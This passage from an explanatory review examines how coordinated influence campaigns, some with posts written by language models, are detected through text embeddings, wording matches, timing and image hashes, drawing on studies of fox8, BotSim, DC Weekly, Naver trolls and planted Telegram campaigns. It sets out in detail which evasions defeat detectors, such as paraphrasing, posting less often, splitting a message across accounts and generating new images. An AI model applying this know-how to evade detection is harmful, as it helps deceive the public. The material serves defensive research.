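and removes every site whose ratio exceeds a chosen limit. If a site run by the campaign receives 2% of its links and 0.01% of everyone else's, the ratio is 200 and the site goes. A regional newspaper with 3% and 1% has a ratio of 3 and stays. The classifier then has to learn from how the campaign uses sites that other people also use. An analyst could treat words in the same way, removing a troll farm's pet phrases before training.

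Removing these features lowers accuracy somewhat on the old campaign, because they identified it most clearly. The remaining features are also closer to what ordinary people post, so the classifier may flag sincere opponents of the wind farm more often.

### Classifiers tested on AI-written text

Fox8, the botnet that wrote its posts with ChatGPT, was an early case in which existing detectors did poorly. The 2023 version of *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* reports that Botometer, a bot detector that combines over 1,000 features of profiles, content and social networks, performed poorly on fox8's accounts. The paper attributes this to Botometer's having been trained before ChatGPT's release. Because Botometer combines so many kinds of features, its poor performance can't be attributed to the writing alone. In the published version, Yang and Menczer (2024) report that classifiers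 of machine-written text also failed to separate these accounts from human ones, although the accounts could still be identified by their coordination.

*BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger test, with 1,907 human accounts from six Reddit news forums and 1,000 simulated accounts run by the language model GPT-4o-mini. The simulated accounts spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and American politics, and discussed other news as cover. A neural network that reads only text had labelled 96% of accounts correctly on a 2015 collection of Twitter bots and 71% on one from 2020. On the BotSim accounts, its accuracy was 51%, while labelling every account human would have given about 66%. A newer text model combined with account data reached 68%.

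Qiao and colleagues retrained each detector on part of the BotSim data before testing it, so the text classifier failed even with hundreds of labelled examples from the new writer. That is more discouraging than a drop caused by testing an old classifier on a new writer. But the task was to tell bots from humans, and the humans came from forums devoted to the same news, so the subject of a post gave little help. Some signal remained in the text. When Qiao and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo to classify accounts, it was right 39% of the time without examples and 71% with five. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, similarly report that text-based detectors did substantially worse on a simulated botnet run by language models.

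Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-National Information Attacks*, got a much better result with a classifier that learned something else. They studied comments on Naver, South Korea's dominant news portal, starting from 70 accounts that the country's Institute for National Security Strategy had publicly identified as foreign trolls. Three of the researchers labelled comments by whether the writer seemed to come from a certain neighbouring state, whether the comment expressed moral condemnation or praise, and which country it targeted. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a few hundred of these comments, used it to label about 50,000 more, and trained a small model on the labelled comments.

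To check whether the small model depended on wording, the researchers had GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,000 test comments. Hardly any of the original phrasing survived. BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.013, while the cosine similarity between the embeddings of old and new comments averaged 0.81. The classifier's F1, averaged over the classes, was 0.841 on the originals and between 0.809 and 0.854 on the four sets of rewrites. The choice of labels probably explains much of this stability. A classifier can learn to separate campaign posts from organic ones by memorising the staff's habits, but those habits are less help in learning who is condemning whom, as this classifier had to.

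In some respects, the test was easier than detecting a real campaign. Besides the comment's text, the classifier received the commenter's username and region, which rewriting doesn't change, and the region alone is nearly enough to identify foreign origin. For the best-scoring set of rewrites, the researchers had told GPT-5 which emotion and targets to preserve, so it may have expressed them more plainly. Each rewrite also started from a comment written by a person, whereas a model working from an operator's brief might choose different arguments as well as different words.

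The Naver comments cover 2006 to 2025, long enough to compare lasting aims with passing subjects. In the comments that Kim and colleagues classified as trolling, condemnation of South Korea predominated under every president, but the names changed with the government. Roh Moo-hyun was among the most frequent targets in well-liked comments in the earliest period, followed later by Park Geun-hye, Moon Jae-in and Yoon Suk-yeol. Park's name would therefore have stopped being a useful feature for a classifier when Moon took office, while attacks on the country's leaders in general would have remained useful. This is only suggestive, because the researchers applied one classifier to all the years instead of training it on early comments and testing it on late ones. The results also depend on which comments that classifier labelled as trolling.

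There is some reason to expect operators to keep condemning South Korea, whether people or AI models write the comments. On average, 51% of the votes on comments condemning South Korea were likes, compared with 36% for comments praising the neighbouring state, and Naver places comments with a higher share of likes nearer the top. A campaign that stopped condemning South Korea to avoid detection would therefore lose readers. But South Koreans condemn their own politicians too. The classifier found condemnation of the country in 57% of the average suspected troll's comments and 18% of the average other user's.

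Kim and colleagues classified accounts by combining the comment scores with behavioural signals such as following known trolls. Their classifier reached an F1 of 0.94 on 70 known trolls and 81 ordinary users, and they then flagged 23,998 of four million users as suspects. Reviewers had counted users as ordinary if none of twenty comments from each looked troll-like, which excluded the sincere critics whom a detector is most likely to mistake for trolls. A false positive rate of 0.5% would account for about 20,000 of the suspects, and 81 people are far too few to measure a rate that small.

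### DC Weekly before and after September 2023

On 20 September 2023, DCWeekly.org began using a language model to rewrite the articles it took from other sites. It posed as an American news site with invented journalists and belonged to a Russian operation that the BBC exposed that December. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues had copied the site's archive before the exposure, and *Generative propaganda* (2025) analyses the 22,889 articles it published from April to November 2023. Before the switch, the operators copied articles word for word from a few sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit and RT, sometimes replacing the source's name with DC Weekly's. Leaked prompts show that a language model rewrote the later articles. Searches for their exact wording no longer found a source, but many still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as an article published elsewhere that day.

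After the switch, the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues based this figure on the busier part of the earlier period, because the site slowed down in the two months before the switch and including them would have exaggerated the increase. They can't rule out that the operation changed in other ways at the same time.

The extra volume did not make the articles less convincing. The researchers chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and surveyed 880 American adults. Reading an article from either period made people more likely to agree with its main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. On this evidence the operators had little reason to return to copying, so anyone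 who had trained a detector on the old articles could not expect the site to publish that kind of article again.

Wack and colleagues also found that the site's topics became broader. They used a statistical model that groups words which tend to occur together into topics, 28 in this case, and estimates what share $p_i$ of each article belongs to each topic. They then calculated the entropy of these shares,

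$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{28}p_i\log p_i,$$

which is 0 for an article entirely about one topic and grows as the article spreads over more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose with every other number of topics they tried. With natural logarithms, an article that is 92% about one topic and 8% about another has an entropy of 0.28, while a split of 83% to 17% gives 0.46.

This average measures how much a typical article mixes topics. A site that published one article on each of 28 subjects would score 0 despite its very broad coverage. The site's sources, which now included Fox News and a range of Russian state media, and a separate classifier that scored articles by subject provide better evidence that the site as a whole changed. Between June and October, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for American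 domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Some of the shift reflects the news, since Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, but the increases in guns and crime remained after the researchers allowed for discussion of Israel and Ukraine.

Such a shift weakens a classifier that recognises a campaign by its subjects. Features learned in June, such as a heavy share of American domestic politics, describe the October articles less well. The site also looks more like an ordinary news outlet, and the few articles that matter to the operators make up a smaller part of it. DC Weekly helped to spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one about President Zelensky buying yachts, and most of its other content served as background for them, much as cover posts do for a troll account.

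None of this compares a language model with human troll writers. Before September, the operators wrote very little themselves and used text written by the staff of other publications. A classifier trained on those articles would have learned the style of The Gateway Pundit and RT. If it failed in October, the change of sources could be as much the cause as the language model.

The operators' slant may change less often than their subjects. Some leaked notes referred to a cynical tone about NATO and the US government, and others to favouring Republicans. An ordinary partisan site might share those views, so slant alone would be a poor reason to flag a site. But where an analyst can match a rewritten article to its source, comparing the two shows what the operators added. A classifier trained on those differences would learn the operators' instructions, which could stay the same even if they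 switched to another model.

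## Searching for accounts that publish similar text

A search for accounts with similar posts needs no examples from an exposed campaign, whereas a classifier does. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), Pacheco, Hui and colleagues proposed the general form of such a search, a network that links accounts by any trace they share, such as images or sequences of hashtags. Programs that link accounts by the wording of their posts also predate chatbots. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a toolkit that could connect accounts posting identical or similar text. When a language model writes the posts, the obvious adaptation is to compare their meaning, which Antonakaki and Ioannidis have tested in detail on Telegram.

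### How the search works

The unit in their test is a channel, a feed that its owner writes and subscribers read. The search scores each channel in four steps.

1. Compute an embedding of every post. The model they chose handles English and Russian together, so a post and its translation get similar embeddings.
2. For two channels $i$ and $j$, count the pairs of posts, one from each channel, that appeared within six hours of each other and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. Call this count $c_{ij}$.
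3. Divide the count by the square root of the product of $n_i$ and $n_j$, the numbers of original posts in the two channels. The result is the tie between them.
4. Do this for every pair of channels, then add up each channel's five strongest ties.

$$w_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i\,n_j}},\qquad S_i=\text{the sum of the five largest } w_{ij}$$

The division corrects for how much each channel publishes. Suppose two campaign channels have published 100 posts each, with 40 matches between them, while two news channels have published 2,500 posts each, with 200 matches. By raw counts, the news channels look five times as coordinated. After the division, the tie between the campaign channels is 40/100 = 0.40, and the tie between the news channels is 200/2,500 = 0.08. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used raw counts in their first tests, and large organic channels ranked above the campaigns, because any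 two outlets that cover the same war will publish many similar posts.

Counting only five ties keeps a channel from scoring high because it slightly resembles a hundred others. In a five-member campaign, at most four of a channel's five counted ties can be to other members. A tie can exceed 1 because one post may match several posts in the other channel.

The threshold of 0.85 applies only to the embedding model they used. Similarity scores can also depend on the length of the texts. In *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, Liu (2026) withdrew an earlier finding that conservative Reddit users began to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. The embeddings had rated long comments as more similar than short ones, and the comments had changed in length. Cutting the same 20,000 comments from 150 words to 10 lowered their average similarity from 0.968 to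 0.904. Random pairs of comments scored about 0.92 with that model and 0.11 with the one Liu used afterwards. Before choosing a threshold, an analyst should therefore check how random pairs score. The analyst should also compare posts of roughly equal length, because a community that writes long posts could otherwise score as unusually similar for that reason alone.

### Twenty campaigns planted in real Telegram data

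Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected every message that 195 public channels published between March and August 2025. Of the 1.07 million messages, about a fifth concerned the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. The researchers started with six channels and found others by following forwarded posts. This method found too many pro-Russian and "alternative geopolitics" channels, which forward a lot, so the researchers searched separately for Israeli, Palestinian, Iranian and Western ones. They included only English and Russian, and the big Israeli outlets post in Hebrew, so Israeli channels published only 5% of the collected messages about the conflict.

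They added invented channels to this material. Each one imitated the style of a real channel and published ten cover posts a day about that day's headlines. In most campaigns, it also published four posts a day promoting the campaign's claim. Some claims included a distinctive name, such as that of a made-up relief group said to divert aid convoys. Others were vague, such as a rumour that a new humanitarian corridor would open. One open-weight language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote all the invented channels' posts.

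In some campaigns, every channel posted the same text. In others, each channel paraphrased the claim, half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, or each channel restated the claim in its borrowed voice. The channels posted either within five minutes of one another or over six hours. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels, with or without a shared link, and ran either during a calm two weeks in July or during the first two weeks of the Iran–Israel war. The 20 campaigns don't cover every combination of these settings. Each campaign had three versions, with new text and different borrowed voices in each.

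The researchers ran five detectors on each campaign. One looked for identical text posted within an hour, one for the same link posted within an hour, and one for channels that posted in the same two-minute intervals more often than their activity would predict. The other two compared posts up to six hours apart, one by wording and the other by meaning.

The wording detector gives rare words more weight than common ones. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) explains that this kind of weighting is used because sharing a rare item is stronger evidence of coordination than sharing a popular one. The usual weight is $\log(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of accounts and $n$ is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a word that 10 accounts use gets a weight of 4.6, and a word that 500 use gets 0.7.

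The table gives each detector's ROC-AUC for half of the campaigns. These campaigns ran in the calm fortnight, contained no links, and had ten channels unless the row gives a different number.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared link | Timing | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copied, spread over six hours | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
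| Reworded, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread, five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Half translated, spread | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Borrowed voices, spread | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread, vague claim | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
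| Borrowed voices, spread, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The search for identical text did perfectly on copied posts but no better than guessing on paraphrases. Timing revealed a campaign only when its channels posted together. The link detector was useless in every row here, but it reached 1.00 when the channels shared a link. Delaying a post or leaving out a link is as easy for an operator as rewording it, so these detectors can miss even an unsophisticated campaign.

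Searches for similar text are still worth running because they take little compute and some people still copy text. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) linked X accounts by the words they used and other signals, and found groups reusing text templates.

Comparing words worked fairly well on the paraphrases as long as the claim contained a distinctive name, which every paraphrase had to repeat. It did worse when the claim was vague, when the campaign was small, and during the war, when its ROC-AUC on a reworded campaign fell to 0.81. The high scores for campaigns in borrowed voices may be slightly inflated, because in 3–6% of those posts the model's rewrite had failed and the channel published the original text, which probably gave the wording detector some easy matches.

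Comparing posts by meaning found every campaign that published four posts a day about its claim. Translation, borrowed voices, the war and the vagueness of the claim made no difference. For a campaign with N channels, at least 87% of the N highest-ranked channels belonged to it.

This test was easier than a real search in two ways. Most of the headlines behind the cover posts came from Russian state outlets, so the cover posts may have resembled one another and raised the campaigns' scores. The campaigns also spread their posts over at most six hours, the length of the detector's window. A campaign whose accounts took turns over a week would produce few matches within any six hours. An analyst could widen the window to a week, but the program would have to compare about 28 times as many pairs of posts, and organic channels would also get many more matches.

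### One post a day

When each channel pushed its vague claim once a day instead of four times, ROC-AUC stayed high, at 0.94 for paraphrases and 0.87 for borrowed voices, but average precision was only 0.32 and 0.18. An analyst who opened the ten highest-ranked channels would have found one campaign channel on average with paraphrases, and usually none with borrowed voices, where precision in the top ten was 0.03. Vague claims alone don't explain the low precision, because the same kind of claim gave an average precision of at least 0.98 with four posts a day.

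The scoring formula explains most of it. Suppose that every post about the claim matches its counterpart in each of the other channels, and that nothing else matches. With $m$ such posts and $c$ cover posts a day, each tie is $m/(m+c)$ and the channel's score is

$$S=\frac{5m}{m+c}.$$

Four posts about the claim and ten cover posts give a score of 20/14, or 1.43. One post about the claim and ten cover posts give 5/11, or 0.45. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also report how real channels score with no campaign present. In the first week of July the median was 0.14, and a tenth of the channels scored above 0.44. So at one post a day, even a campaign whose paraphrases all matched would rank below about 19 of the 195 organic channels, which is enough to keep it out of the top ten.

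Watching for longer hardly helps, because the score is a proportion. After two months the campaign would have four times as many matches and posts, so its score would still be about 0.45. A longer period would lower the scores of organic channels that scored high by chance in one week, but not the scores of those that relay the same news agencies every day.

### Organic channels that resemble a campaign

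To find eight of the ten channels in the one-post-a-day campaign with borrowed voices, the threshold had to be so low that the detector also flagged 16.6% of the organic channels. With about 195 of those, that makes 32 false alarms, and precision is

$$\frac{0.8\times 10}{0.8\times 10+0.166\times 195}=\frac{8}{40.4}\approx 20\%.$$

Four out of five flagged channels would be organic. For campaigns that posted four times a day, the detector flagged at most 0.3% of organic channels (less than one channel), and its precision was about 93%.

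One channel in twenty belonged to the campaign here, a high share that raises precision. If the same ten campaign channels were hidden among 2,000 organic channels and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be 2.4%.

The errors fell mostly on a few communities. The detector flagged 30% of the alternative-geopolitics channels, the highest rate, along with 29% of the channels that compile open-source intelligence, 27% of those aligned with Iran and its allies, and 16% of the pro-Russian ones. These channels relay the same agencies or echo one another, so their posts really are similar. At the same 80% recall, during the war, the wording detector instead flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Changing the detector can thus change which political community comes under suspicion, although the groups are too small for the exact percentages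 to mean much, and the researchers assigned the political labels themselves.

"Organic" means that the researchers had not planted the channel. Nobody knows whether any of the 195 organic channels belong to real covert campaigns, and the collection includes Russian and Iranian state outlets. Some of the 32 false alarms may therefore be correct detections of coordination the researchers did not plant, in which case the true precision would be higher by an unknown amount.

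### When AI models write the background too

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then moved the campaigns into a simulation. The same language model wrote the posts for 100 channels, each based on the description, sample posts and posting habits of a real one, and 20 state-affiliated channels supplied the news by replaying their real messages. Every detector failed in the simulation. The search by meaning, which had found the reworded campaign perfectly in real data, scored 0.61 and 0.58 in two runs with that campaign. To find eight of the campaign's ten channels, it had to flag more than half of the 120 organic ones.

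The simulated channels looked coordinated even with no campaign present, because one model had generated posts from the same news a hundred times and the results were much alike. Their median score was 6.1, against 0.14 for the real channels in the same week. The score is the sum of five ties, so a typical simulated channel averaged more than one match per post with its closest neighbours.

The campaign channels also published far more cover posts in the simulation, 45.5 a day instead of ten. By the formula above, the posts about the claim would then contribute only 20/49.5, or 0.40. That would have been too little to keep the campaign at the top of the ranking even among real channels, and it is hardly noticeable against a median of 6.1. So the experiment changed two things at once, as the researchers acknowledge. The extra cover posts alone might have hidden the campaign from an analyst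 who reads only the top ten.

Organic channels in the simulation could also be persuaded. In some runs, the researchers made each campaign channel visible to five organic ones. Those channels rarely forwarded its posts, but organic channels published 24 to 50 posts per run that restated the campaign's claim in their own words. When no organic channel could see the campaign, none restated the claim. In each run with the reworded campaign, 15 organic channels took up the claim, and the detector flagged 11 of them as campaign members.

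Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that the channels a campaign has persuaded are among those most likely to be mistaken for its members. That is plausible, because those channels now publish the campaign's message, but the numbers support it only weakly. The detector flagged 11 of the 15 persuaded channels, which is not much more than the eight or so expected by chance, since it flagged about 65 of the 120 organic channels in those runs. A test against real channels, where false alarms are rarer, would be more convincing.

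How far this applies to real platforms depends on how much ordinary users write with AI and how similar the resulting posts are. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. Social media posts seem to contain less. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop* gives figures for April to June 2026 from Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector. On X, AI had written 9% of posts between 50 and 250 words and 29% of longer ones. On Reddit the figures were 3% and 13%, and on LinkedIn 30% and 41%. According to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam*, the data come from people who agreed to share what Pangram's browser extension found as they scrolled,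 so the figures describe those people's feeds, not whole platforms. The figures also exclude posts under 50 words.

Studies of similarity find that AI text is more uniform than human text, though far less uniform than in the simulation. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, compared new websites and found that those with AI text were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the rest (average cosine similarity of 0.070 versus 0.053). They found no significant loss of variety in style. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) used questions from real Reddit discussions to start conversations among groups of three AI agents. The agents' conversations scored 0.367 on a measure of semantic diversity, compared with 0.507 for the human conversations.

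*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) covers a case closer to that of a resident who has a chatbot tidy up a complaint about the wind farm. Models revising people's essays shifted the meaning of every essay in much the same direction, while people's own revisions were smaller and more varied. Writers who only asked the model for information kept their own voice.

A small change in average similarity could still have a large effect on a detector that counts only very similar pairs. Suppose the similarities between posts about a war follow a bell curve with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If AI writing raised the average to 0.4, the share of pairs above 0.85 would grow about elevenfold. Real similarities may not follow a bell curve, but the example shows why the average alone isn't enough to infer the effect on false alarms.

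Liu studied six million comments, posted up to the end of 2025, from two political forums on Reddit. With comment length held fixed, Liu found no reliable sign that ChatGPT's release made conservatives there write more alike. This isn't surprising, given how little AI text Pangram found in short Reddit posts. The simulation is best read as a worst case, in which one model writes for nearly everyone from the same news.

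There is some evidence that using different models would not restore the variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Even answers that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. The shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also made the answers more varied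 just by changing the prompt.

Forty campaign accounts that share a careless prompt will sound alike, which helps the analyst. But forty residents who each ask a chatbot for a short complaint about turbines may also sound alike, and they have no reason to ask it for variety. A careful operator has a reason to, so on a platform where many people post through chatbots, the campaign's posts might vary more than the organic posts around them.

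### Must a shared message leave a trace?

The argument for comparing meaning is that a campaign cannot vary its message much without weakening it. The Telegram results give this limited support. Ten channels with different voices, half of them in another language, were easy to find when they made the claim four times a day.

But organic communities also share messages, and they do so within minutes of an event. Cho and Yoon (2026), in *Amplification to Synthesis*, grouped tweets by meaning from the evening of the American presidential debate on 10 September 2024. One group contained 1,372 posts about Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris, almost all of them original posts. On average, two posts shared only a fifth of their combined vocabulary. Cho and Yoon see such groups as a possible sign of generative AI in influence operations, though they say their data can't confirm it. A simpler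 explanation is that many people were reacting to the endorsement, which Swift had just made. The comparison set, from 2016, came from known Russian trolls, whereas the 2024 tweets came from a general collection about the election, so comparing them is weak evidence of how campaigns have changed. The Swift tweets do show that many people can make the same claim at the same time, in different words, without a campaign behind them.

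Finding a tight group of accounts is therefore weak evidence on its own. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, reached the same conclusion for behavioural signals in the 26 Twitter campaigns that Seckin and colleagues prepared. Their search programs returned groups that were significantly denser than chance even when they were not the campaign. They also cite a case in which apparent coordination between states' campaigns disappeared once researchers added organic accounts for comparison. An analyst has to ask how similar the accounts would be if each were reacting independently to the same news. For text, that means comparing them with organic accounts that cover the same subjects, and perhaps giving less weight to a match when half the channels said something similar that day. Antonakaki and Ioannidis didn't try such a weighting. One drawback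 is that a campaign's claim would lose weight as organic channels repeated it.

The argument's other weakness is that a campaign can keep its message intact but repeat it less often. At one post a day, each channel delivers the claim a quarter as often. This weakens the campaign, but it can compensate by running longer or using more accounts. DC Weekly worked somewhat like this, publishing a few invented stories among many rewritten articles.

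Adding accounts makes the group larger, which should in principle make it easier to find. Iannucci and colleagues calculate how strong the signal between each pair of campaign accounts must be for an exhaustive search to find a group of $k$ accounts among $n$:

$$\mu=2\sqrt{\frac{\log(n/k)}{k-1}}$$

The signal $\mu$ is measured in standard deviations of the scores that unconnected pairs get by chance. It has to exceed 1.43 to find 10 accounts among 1,000, and 0.57 to find 40, which is 60% less. But when channels post about the claim once a day instead of four times, with ten cover posts, the tie between two channels falls by 68%, from 0.29 to 0.09. If the signal falls in proportion to the tie, an operator who uses four times as many accounts and has each post about the claim a quarter as often delivers it just as many times and is slightly harder to find.

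This calculation is rough, because the formula holds for very large populations and assumes that pairs of organic accounts are independent, which is not true of news channels. An exhaustive search is also too slow in practice. But the calculation shows what is lost by basing a score on five ties, since a quiet campaign of 40 channels then scores no higher than one of ten, even though it has more channels to find.

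An operator could also divide the message among accounts. In the wind farm campaign, one account might complain only about the fish, another about electricity bills and a third about the mayor. The posts would serve the same aim, but few pairs might reach a similarity of 0.85. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had all the channels in a campaign restate the same claim at around the same time, so their results don't show whether a detector would connect the three accounts.

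## Comparing images, video and synthetic voices

An account that rewords its claim in every post may still reuse its pictures. The troll farm in St Petersburg had a creative department, so many writers used pictures made by a few designers, and a shared picture could link accounts whose texts had nothing in common. An operator with an image generator can instead make a new picture for every post.

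### Copies and look-alikes

Programs match pictures in two main ways. Perceptual hashes find copies of the same picture, and embeddings find different pictures that show similar things.

A perceptual hash is a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes a picture or saves it at lower quality. A common version is pHash.

1. Shrink the picture to 32 by 32 grey pixels.
2. Describe it as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark down to fine detail.
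3. Keep the strengths of 64 of the broadest patterns.
4. Write a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

The program compares two pictures by counting the positions where their codes differ, called the Hamming distance. Copies have a distance of 0 or slightly more. Unrelated pictures differ in about 32 of the 64 positions, and if each position were an independent coin toss, a pair would differ in 10 or fewer once in 100 million comparisons. Larger collections need a stricter threshold because they contain more pairs. With 1.8 million pictures, there are 1.6 trillion pairs, so a threshold of 10 would wrongly match about 16,000 unrelated pairs.

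For image embeddings, two of the studies below used ResNet50, a neural network that learned to name the objects in photographs and turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. Many image studies compare these lists by straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity. For lists scaled to length 1, the two are related by

$$d^2=2\,(1-\cos(a,b)),$$

so they rank pairs in the same order.

In *Measuring China's Propaganda Using Machine Learning on Images and Text*, Bailey (2023) picked a random picture from a set of 125,870, taken from articles that China's openly state-controlled media had shared on Facebook. It showed produce at a market, and so did the ten pictures with the nearest embeddings. A perceptual hash would probably have matched none of those ten.

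### When a model draws every picture

Suppose the wind farm campaign asks an image generator forty times for dead fish on a beach with turbines on the horizon. The fish and the clouds are in different places each time, so the hashes look unrelated. The embeddings are close together, but they are also close to the embedding of a photograph that a resident took of dead fish on that beach.

| Two pictures | Perceptual hash | Embedding |
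|---|---|---|
| The same file, resized or recompressed | Match | Match |
| The same picture, mirrored or heavily cropped | Usually no match | Usually a match |
| Two outputs from one prompt | No match | Usually a match |
| Different scenes in one house style | No match | Depends on what the network learned |
| Two residents' photographs of a similar scene | No match | Often a match, and a false alarm |

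A shared house style is the hardest similarity to detect. If the campaign draws the fish, the bills and the mayor as cartoons in the same style, a network trained to name objects may place the cartoon of the mayor closer to a press photograph of the mayor than to the cartoon of the fish. To find images by style, an analyst needs an embedding trained to recognise style.

The table lists the results expected from how the methods work. There appears to be no published controlled test of image matching on a campaign that uses AI-generated images, so its recall and false positive rate are unknown. An experimenter could adapt the comparison of paid writers with a language model by using designers and an image generator instead. Some of the organic accounts in the test should use the same generator, because those accounts are the most likely to be flagged by mistake.

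### What the Russian trolls copied

The evidence on human-run campaigns is much better. Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the Use of Images in State-Sponsored Information Warfare Operations*, applied pHash to 1.8 million images that the Internet Research Agency's accounts had posted on Twitter, and found that 43% had exactly the same hash as another image. Grouping images with similar hashes gave 78,624 clusters containing 753,634 images, or almost ten per cluster. But at least half of the clusters contained only one distinct hash, so a typical cluster was a single picture posted repeatedly, and the method found few variants.

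Many of these copies are weak evidence of coordination. When a tweet contained a link, Twitter automatically attached a preview picture from the linked page. These previews appeared in 11.8% of the agency's tweets, while only 7.2% had a picture uploaded by the account. Any two people who link to the same news story get the same preview, and for some stories it is only the news site's logo. An analyst should therefore treat previews as shared links and search for copies only among uploaded pictures. The 43% is also a share of images, not accounts, so one account that posted the same picture fifty times would raise it.

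The pictures had no dominant theme. Zannettou and colleagues used Google's image-recognition service to label one representative picture per cluster, and in a sample of 500 clusters the label was appropriate 83.7% of the time. "Russia" was the most common label, at 3.5% of clusters, followed by Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump and "car". A search for any one subject would have found only a small part of the agency's pictures. Most of the accounts' tweets before 2016 had no pictures, so an image detector built on those tweets would have had few examples to train on.

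Comparing images can still reveal coordination that other methods miss. *Revealing Coordinated Image-Sharing in Social Media* (Zhu, Graham and colleagues, 2023) mapped coordinated retweeting and image-sharing in pro-Russian campaigns on Twitter. Coordinated image-sharing was more widespread than coordinated retweeting, and the accounts involved formed networks with a different structure.

### Links that the method creates

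An analyst who searches with embeddings has to decide how close two images must be to count as similar. In *Coordinated through a Web of Images*, Ng, Moffitt and Carley (2022) computed ResNet50 embeddings for 3,801 images that Twitter had linked to campaigns from China, Iran, Russia and Venezuela. They connected each image to its $k$ nearest neighbours instead of setting a fixed distance. They set $k=\log N$, where $N$ is the number of images being compared, which gives six or seven neighbours with natural logarithms. They then connected two accounts if any of their images were neighbours.

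The largest groups of images had recognisable themes. The Chinese ones included memes mocking the exiled billionaire Guo Wengui, along with pictures of luxury goods, food, travel and pop stars. The Russian ones included military scenes, food, travel and distorted pictures of Democratic politicians. The Venezuelan memes mostly had large white lettering over a photograph, while the Iranian ones looked like comics.

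Ng and colleagues compared the networks by their clustering coefficient, which is higher when an image's neighbours are also neighbours of one another, and by their fragmentation, which is higher when more of the network is disconnected.

| Measure | China | Iran | Russia | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 598 | 890 | 1,106 | 1,207 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.140 | 0.110 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
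| Fragmentation | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.000 | 0.149 |

They take China's higher clustering as a sign of more coordinated image use, and Russia's lack of fragmentation as a possible sign of high-level coordination. Neither conclusion is well supported, because they had no organic accounts for comparison. The images do cluster, since the clustering coefficient would be about 0.02 or less if the same number of links connected them at random. But holiday photos from a thousand strangers would also cluster by subject, such as beaches or food.

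The method also links images that are not alike. Every image has a nearest neighbour, so a picture of a tank in a collection of kitten pictures would still get six or seven links. The effect is stronger between accounts. Suppose 50 unconnected accounts post 20 pictures each, and each picture is linked to seven others at random. Any two accounts would then have 5.6 links between them on average, and more than 99% of pairs would have at least one. Ng and colleagues found dense account networks and called this consistent with accounts that Twitter had removed for coordination, but the method could produce a dense network from almost any set of accounts.

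Fragmentation is even harder to interpret. The paper reports isolated images, especially in the Venezuelan data, where many of them were "Breaking News" pictures. A plain nearest-neighbour network has no isolated images, so the researchers must have removed some links in a step they don't describe. The copying that an analyst hopes to find could also increase fragmentation. If a campaign posts the same picture eight times and each image is linked to its seven nearest neighbours, the eight copies use all their links on one another and may form a separate piece of the network.

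A distance threshold avoids most of these problems, since a picture with nothing similar to it gets no links. *Israel-Hamas War on X* used embeddings to group near-duplicate pictures, then linked accounts that had posted pictures from the same group, much as it linked accounts by shared hashtags. Researchers still need to check the threshold against organic accounts, because a loose one connects everyone who photographed the same protest, while tightening it too far leaves little beyond copies.

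### Political slant and profile pictures

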